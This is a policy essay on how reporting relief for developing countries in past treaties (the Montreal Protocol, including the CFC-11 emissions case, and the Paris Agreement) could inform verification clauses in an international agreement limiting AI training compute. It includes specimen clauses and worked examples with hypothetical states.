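The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives developing countries a different kind of relief, in the form of extra time and money. Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first chemicals listed. Industrial countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of gases that includes CFC-11, by January 1, 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until January 1, 2010. Industrial countries also pay into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching and helps pay for the national offices that collect the data.

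Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires every party to submit figures on its production, imports and exports of each controlled substance within nine months of the end of the year, so China has to meet the same deadline as the United States. In 1994 the parties also decided that countries with only provisional Article 5 status could lose it, and the relief that came with it, if they failed to report their baseline data.

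A treaty can let a country keep doing something that others must already have stopped doing, or it can let the country report less about what it does. In 2005 a Chinese factory could still legally make CFCs for domestic use when an American one could not, but both governments had to report the amounts. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target, so a developing country already has great freedom over what to do, and the flexibility rules also let it report less. The original small quantities protocol gave relief only from reporting. Saudi Arabia had the same duty as Japan not to build a nuclear bomb, but it did not have to provide the information that would show whether it was complying.

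Relief from an obligation damages verification much less than relief from reporting, because other governments can still see how far behind the country is and whether it is on course to catch up.

CFCs were also easier to report than greenhouse gases because a limited number of chemical plants made them. New AI chips also come from a limited number of plants, but the comparison is worrying too, because small, undeclared producers later broke the CFC ban.

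### How scientists found the undeclared CFC-11

China had officially stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses in 2007, ahead of its deadline, and governments reported almost no production of CFC-11 anywhere after 2010. The amount of the gas in the air should have kept falling at a steady or slightly changing pace, while old foam and refrigerators leaked what they still contained.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. Weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

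Finding the source took another year. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Both stations pick up pollution when the wind blows from China. By combining the spikes in CFC-11 with weather models, the team estimated in May 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other regions that no station covered well enough.

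The Chinese government denied large-scale illegal production but sent inspectors to more than a thousand foam companies and closed some illegal workshops. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a company that had bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11. Later studies found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, and that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year. China also started building its own monitoring network and, from March 2024, raised the fines for making or using banned substances. The other parties never formally declared China in breach of the treaty.

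The declarations were wrong, or at least incomplete, but scientists could call the emissions unexpected only because every government had reported its production and the total was close to zero. If China had been allowed to omit CFC-11 from its reports, or to submit figures three years late, it could have attributed the rise to a source it had not yet counted.

The precedent has two serious weaknesses for AI. First, the proof came from air outside the country that anyone could sample, and a training run leaves no such trace. Second, even with that evidence, scientists took about six years from the start of the rise to locate the source, which was fast enough only because ozone damage builds up slowly.

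Second, a grace period could do more harm in an AI agreement than it did for CFCs. Ten extra years of CFC production delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but each tonne did limited harm and the production eventually stopped. If an AI agreement gave one country even one extra year before a limit on training applied, its developers could train the model the limit was meant to prevent and still have it afterward.

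## How to draft and test a relief clause for an AI agreement

Drafters can't copy a clause unchanged from any of these treaties into an AI agreement, because limits that suit plutonium or phosgene do not suit computing power. They also have no negotiated AI text to amend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts international proposals on compute at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Drafters should first settle who gets relief, since a rule that is harmless for a country with 600 chips could ruin the agreement if it also covered a country with a million. The examples below again assume an agreement meant to detect training runs of 10²⁶ operations before they finish.

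### Who qualifies

Eligibility for relief could depend on a country's development status, its capacity or its amount of compute. Development status is the easiest to negotiate, because governments already have lists of developing countries and can apply them without assessing each country's capacity. But a status test fails if a listed country is building some of the world's largest data centers, and the climate lists already include at least one such country.

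A capacity test fits the purpose of relief better because it would help a ministry with too few statisticians, whether the country is rich or poor. But someone has to judge capacity, and it can change with the next year's budget. If a government says it lacks figures it has published elsewhere, that would suggest it is claiming relief it doesn't need.

A compute test ties relief to what a country could do with its chips, but it can treat a rich country with few chips as leniently as a poor one. If many countries report totals just under the limit, they are probably adjusting what they declare more than what data centers they build.

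The safest combination is to base standing relief on compute and allow only short extensions for named items on grounds of capacity. Development status can then go in the preamble and the funding rules.

Drafters also have to choose the chip limit. The example run would take 1,000 H100s about eight years today. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the same chips could match it in about 960 days if they started a year from now, and in about 320 days if they started two years from now. The second figure is close to the longest run worth doing, which Epoch AI estimates at about 260 days, so a limit of 1,000 chips would be safe for roughly two years. To keep the original margin, the limit would have to fall to 12 chips after four years, fewer than the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would register.

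The H100-equivalent, as a unit, also needs to be defined. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter, less exact numbers, while Scher and colleagues define the unit mainly by 16-bit speed. A chip that is unusually slow at one kind of arithmetic would count for less under the method that relies on it.

### What may be relaxed, and what may not

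A long list of relaxed rules, like the sixteen in the Paris system, makes it easier for hesitant governments to join, but a short list is easier for inspectors to work with because they know which information may be missing. A general right to report "as far as possible" would be the quickest to negotiate but would leave inspectors with almost nothing to enforce. Whichever option drafters choose, they should worry if more countries claim the same relaxed rule in every reporting round.

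Going by the earlier ranking, a clause could safely relax the rules on reports about past years, on the form and frequency of small countries' reports, and on the deadline for reporting serial numbers at declared sites.

Exceptions could also depend on the activity rather than the country. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body authorize special treatment for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even for training runs above the normal ceiling. This would help a poor country that wants a medical model, and inspectors would still oversee the run. Such exceptions depend on developers describing the purpose honestly, so inspectors would have reason to look more closely if "medical" training suddenly increased.

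An AI agreement should never allow relief from four duties: an opening count of chips, the location of every site above a small size, notice of large training runs before they start, and access for inspectors. Inspectors could not easily get what each of these provides from elsewhere, so all four belong on the list, even though every fixed duty gives some government a reason not to sign.

The duty to give notice should fall on the developer's home state wherever the chips are. Otherwise a developer in an exempt country could rent 100,000 chips abroad.

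The fixed duties should also override the secrecy rules. An intelligence agency might limit what inspectors see inside a building, but it should not be able to leave the building off the list. Otherwise, countries could stop claiming incapacity and cite national security to withhold the same information.

### Who judges the claim

The country could decide for itself whether it qualifies for relief, as under the Paris rules. This is quick and avoids an intrusive inquiry, and a wrong decision does little harm if the country has very few chips. The arrangement fails if large, well-staffed governments claim as much relief as small ones and nobody is allowed to ask why.

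The treaty's own technical staff would know the evidence best and could treat similar requests for relief alike, but governments may not trust them, especially if most come from a few countries. An independent panel would look fairer but work more slowly. A vote by member governments would carry more authority, but governments would vote with their allies on a technical question. Refusals that follow those alliances would be a sign of bias, and if no request is ever refused, the requests are probably not being properly assessed.

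Technical staff seem the best choice to decide relief claims, with appeals going to a panel. The MIRI draft would have to change for this to work, because it would let the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, including a refusal of their own claims. Drafters could fix this by barring a claimant from the decision on its own claim.

The rules that apply while a claim is pending may matter more than who decides it. A country gains from delay if relief starts as soon as it asks, but loses from delay if full duties apply until the decision. The MIRI draft's dispute process is fast, requiring a state to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even in five days, though, 100,000 H100s could do about a sixth of the example run.

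### When relief ends

The Paris rules set no end date for any country's relief, and the review due by 2028 may not add one. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a discussion paper from the American climate policy group C2ES, examines how governments can update the rules without reopening sensitive areas of negotiation. Relief is probably one of those areas, and the countries that benefit from it would have to agree to give it up.

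An AI agreement could let each country set its own end date for relief, which allows for differences in staffing but fails if the dates pass without improvement. It could instead set a fixed expiry date, after which the country would have to ask again. A third option is to end relief when a trigger occurs, such as approval of a large data center. Expiry dates account for slow changes like better algorithms, and triggers account for sudden ones, so a clause needs both. Renewal requests that repeat last year's explanation word for word would suggest that the expiry date had become a formality.

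The MIRI draft would hold a review conference every three years, though it says that even this may be too slow for AI. By the estimate above, a limit of 1,000 H100s would be unsafe before the first conference met. Relief should therefore last no more than a year at a time.

### What the country receives and gives in return

The Paris Agreement promises developing countries support for reporting, whether or not they claim relief, but applying for that support has itself been a burden. In the UNFCCC's 2018 decision, governments asked the Global Environment Facility to consider letting a country apply once for money to cover several reports.

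Help with a specific gap would be more useful in an AI agreement. If a government says it has nobody to record serial numbers, the technical body can send two people with scanners. Turning them down would weaken the government's claim. Rivals could use such visits to learn about each other's data centers, so the country should be able to reject particular individuals. The help has failed if funding continues but the gap doesn't shrink.

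In return for reporting relief, inspectors could ask for nothing, for more visits, or for permission to get the country's purchase records directly from chip suppliers. Asking for nothing spares weak administrations extra work but does not replace the information lost. Extra visits and supplier records replace some of it and make relief less attractive to a government with something to hide. These conditions might feel like a punishment for being poor, but in a country with one data center, a visit takes a day and covers everything. Access is failing if inspectors regularly wait longer than the clause allows or find rooms they cannot enter.

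### Two specimen clauses

Both clauses below are illustrations. The first transfers the Paris approach to AI:

> A developing country Party that needs relief because of limited capacity may (a) submit data up to three years old; (b) leave out types of AI chip for which it has no data; (c) give a national total instead of a list of sites; and (d) answer inspectors' questions in writing instead of admitting them. Each Party decides for itself whether it needs this relief. It shall name the items it relaxes, briefly describe the obstacle, and estimate when it will improve. Inspectors shall not question its decision, its capacity or its dates.

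The second ties relief to compute:

> 1. A Party qualifies for relief if the AI chips in its territory total less than 1,000 H100-equivalents and it does not manufacture AI chips. It may then file a short report once a year instead of a full report every 90 days.
>
> 2. Any other Party may ask once for up to 90 extra days to supply the serial numbers of chips it held when this agreement began.
>
> 3. No Party may omit or delay its opening count of chips, the location of any site above 100 H100-equivalents, advance notice of a reportable training run by a developer based in its territory, or access for inspectors.
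>
> 4. The technical body shall decide each claim within 30 days, using sales records and other outside evidence, and shall publish its reasons. Full duties apply until it decides.
>
> 5. Relief under paragraph 1 ends after 12 months unless the technical body renews it. It ends at once if the Party passes the limit, approves a site that would take it past the limit, or gives notice of withdrawal.
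>
> 6. A Party that receives relief shall admit inspectors within 48 hours and let suppliers disclose what they sell to it. The technical body shall provide staff and software on request.

### Three invented states

Suppose three states call themselves developing countries and claim all the relief that each clause offers. The small state has 600 H100s in a data center that opened last year. The mid-sized state has the equivalent of 30,000, spread over 12 sites with several private owners. The frontier state has a million. The stocks of the last two have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as world sales of AI computing power.

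| | Small state | Mid-sized state | Frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual stock, in H100-equivalents | 600 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations on all its chips | 13 years | 96 days | 3 days |
| Chips declared under the Paris-style clause | None, because the data predate the site | A total of about 1,900 | A total of about 64,000 |
| Time for the run on the undeclared chips | 13 years | 103 days | 3 days |
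| Chips declared under the compute clause | 600, once a year | All, by site, every 90 days | All, by site, every 90 days |
| Possible delay under the compute clause | None | 90 days, once, for serial numbers | 90 days, once, for serial numbers |
| Notice of large training runs | Paris-style: up to three years late. Compute: before they start | Same | Same |
| Visits | Paris-style: may refuse. Compute: within 48 hours | Paris-style: may refuse. Compute: ordinary schedule, or 48 hours during a delay | Same as mid-sized |

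The small state could claim relief under either clause without endangering anyone. The other two could use the Paris-style clause to hide nearly all the chips that matter. The frontier state could leave out 936,000 H100-equivalents and still comply fully.

The compute clause is hardest on the mid-sized state, which has to survey a dozen sites with a small staff, while the frontier state has a large bureaucracy. A middle tier of relief would be too risky. With a limit of 5,000 H100s, the example run would take about 580 days at first, but better algorithms would cut that to under 260 days within about nine months. Extra staff would help the mid-sized state at much less risk.

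Reporting requirements under the clause also jump at 1,000 H100s. A country with 990 reports once a year and one with 1,010 reports every 90 days, so some governments would be tempted to undercount. The 48-hour visits are the main protection against that.

### Strictness and participation

A strict clause might keep some countries out of the agreement, and nothing on their territory would then be verified under it. Turnout under the Paris Agreement, which offers relief, gives this worry some support. The UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) covers more than 100 first reports, from countries that produced about 75 percent of the world's emissions in 2020. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these countries would have reported under stricter rules. Some took no relief, but others might not have reported without it.

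The number of countries that join also matters less for AI, because the chips are concentrated in a few hands. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An agreement could lose a hundred countries with few chips and still cover most of the danger, as long as those countries did not become havens for new data centers. Losing the United States or China would defeat its purpose. Relief for small countries would therefore do little harm to verification, but it would also bring little compute into the agreement. Relief for a frontier power might bring in a great deal of compute that inspectors then could not see.

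Drafters have other ways to attract a frontier power. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or run large AI clusters, and members might gain access to computing power for permitted uses. This is a strong incentive for most countries, but it depends on the United States and China having already joined and denying chips to everyone else.

Secrecy may matter more to those two. The same draft has the technical body pass everything it receives to both governments. The United States would therefore get the serial numbers of chips in Chinese data centers, which could help it trace smugglers. A rule that kept serial numbers inside the technical body and barred their use for export control might do more to persuade China to join than permission to report late. The United States might object, correctly, that such a rule protects smugglers. It would have to decide whether it cared more about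 past smuggling or about knowing what the chips are being used for now.

A lax clause can also drive countries away. Harack and colleagues note that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. A government that has told its own developers to stop at a certain size will not accept a rival's three-year-old total for long. It may formally stay in the agreement but plan as if the rival were cheating, and the agreement would then restrain nobody. This is a good reason to deny relief to frontier states, though not to a country with 600 chips.

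### A test that needs the disputed data

The most serious objection to the compute clause is that it is circular. Inspectors need to know how many chips a country has before they can decide whether it may report less about them. The original small quantities protocol had the same flaw.

Sales records can provide a check on a country's own declaration because they come from the sellers. The technical body would collect delivery records from the few companies that sell AI chips, adjust them for known resales, and compare the result with customs data. It would then publish an estimated range for each country. A country would qualify if its whole range was below the limit of 1,000. If the range included the limit, the country would have to admit inspectors for a count. If the whole range was far above the limit, the country would have full duties regardless of its declaration.

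Rough figures are enough for this, as they would be for ranking countries. Even if the estimate for the frontier state were ten times too high, the state would still be a hundred times over the limit. Large errors matter only near the limit, where a country has at most a few sites and inspectors could count the chips in days. The records are weakest for countries that make their own chips, so the specimen clause excludes those countries from relief.

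The records have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the 4.5 million chips Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Sellers also record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not start running in a data center until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's data show who owns chips, but not where they are or who rents them, so a Microsoft data center in the small state could appear only as part of Microsoft's total. The technical body could solve much of this problem by requiring the largest owners to list their chips by country.

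Smuggling is harder to deal with. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, less than half its median estimate of the true number. Customs figures can reveal some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Part of this $3.2 billion gap could come from goods that passed through a third country, or from different customs rules. If the whole amount had been spent on H100s at about $31,000 each, it would have bought roughly 100,000, enough to complete the example run in 29 days.

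Sales records are therefore enough to determine who qualifies for relief in nearly every case. They cannot replace the register, because a few thousand missing chips could greatly affect what a frontier state trains without changing its classification.

### Relief compared with exit

A frontier state might threaten to leave unless it gets relief, so drafters need to know how much worse its exit would be than granting relief. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left on November 4, 2020, and rejoined on February 19, 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). President Trump ordered the second withdrawal on January 20, 2025. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records the formal notification a week later, with an effective date of January 27, 2026.

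The country is also leaving the 1992 climate convention. It gave notice on February 27, 2026, and will remain a member until February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It no longer has to submit a biennial transparency report, but it still has to submit a yearly emissions inventory. Governments confirmed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) that convention members outside the Paris Agreement keep their reporting duties under the convention.

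The United States stopped reporting well before those duties ended. CBS News reported that in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to publish the inventory for the first time in nearly 30 years. The April 15 deadline fell 11 weeks after the notice to leave the Paris Agreement and more than ten months before the notice to leave the convention. The United States did not submit an inventory in 2026 either. The UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) lists 43 Annex I members, counting the EU, and only the American row is blank, while Ukraine filed a day early despite being at war.

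Outsiders have filled much of the gap so far. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the 2025 data through a freedom-of-information request. On April 15, 2026, the University of Maryland published its own inventory, which the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) says uses the same methods and data as the EPA's. E&E News reported that the agency never explained why it had stopped.

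These substitutes may not last, because the EPA has proposed ending the program under which companies report their emissions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026), the agency also moved to postpone the deadline for 2025 data, and environmental groups sued in April over the delay.

Other governments lost less from China's reporting relief than from the American exit. China left out 14 years of its inventory and used older data, but it sent official figures, answered reviewers' questions and has another report due. The United States has sent no new inventory and faces no further Paris review. The world still has a detailed picture of American emissions because the country had published a yearly inventory for nearly three decades, and its public records and universities make it possible to continue the series for a while.

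If a frontier state left an AI agreement, outsiders could not replace its reports as they can for emissions. A university cannot reconstruct a training run from fuel statistics, and American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and classified material. Inspectors would still have satellites, sales records and spies. If the state stayed under the Paris-style clause, they would gain only a declaration covering about 6 percent of its computing power and a legal promise that they could not check. Keeping the state in on those terms would gain the others very little, so its threat to leave is a weak argument for granting such relief. The threat is a better argument for a concession that barely weakens inspection, such as 90 extra days to report serial numbers.

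Relief might not keep a country from leaving. Trump complained about the Paris Agreement's cost to Americans and its lenient treatment of other countries, including China's freedom to keep raising its emissions. A concession to one frontier power could give the other a reason to leave.

The gap between the American notices and the missing reports also matters for the withdrawal clause. A year's notice does not protect the other parties if reports stop when it begins, because 100,000 H100s could complete a dozen example runs during that year. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, under supervision, during 12 months' notice. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A frontier power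 would probably refuse such a term, but it might accept a milder one that ended all relief when it gave notice and kept monitors running until it left.
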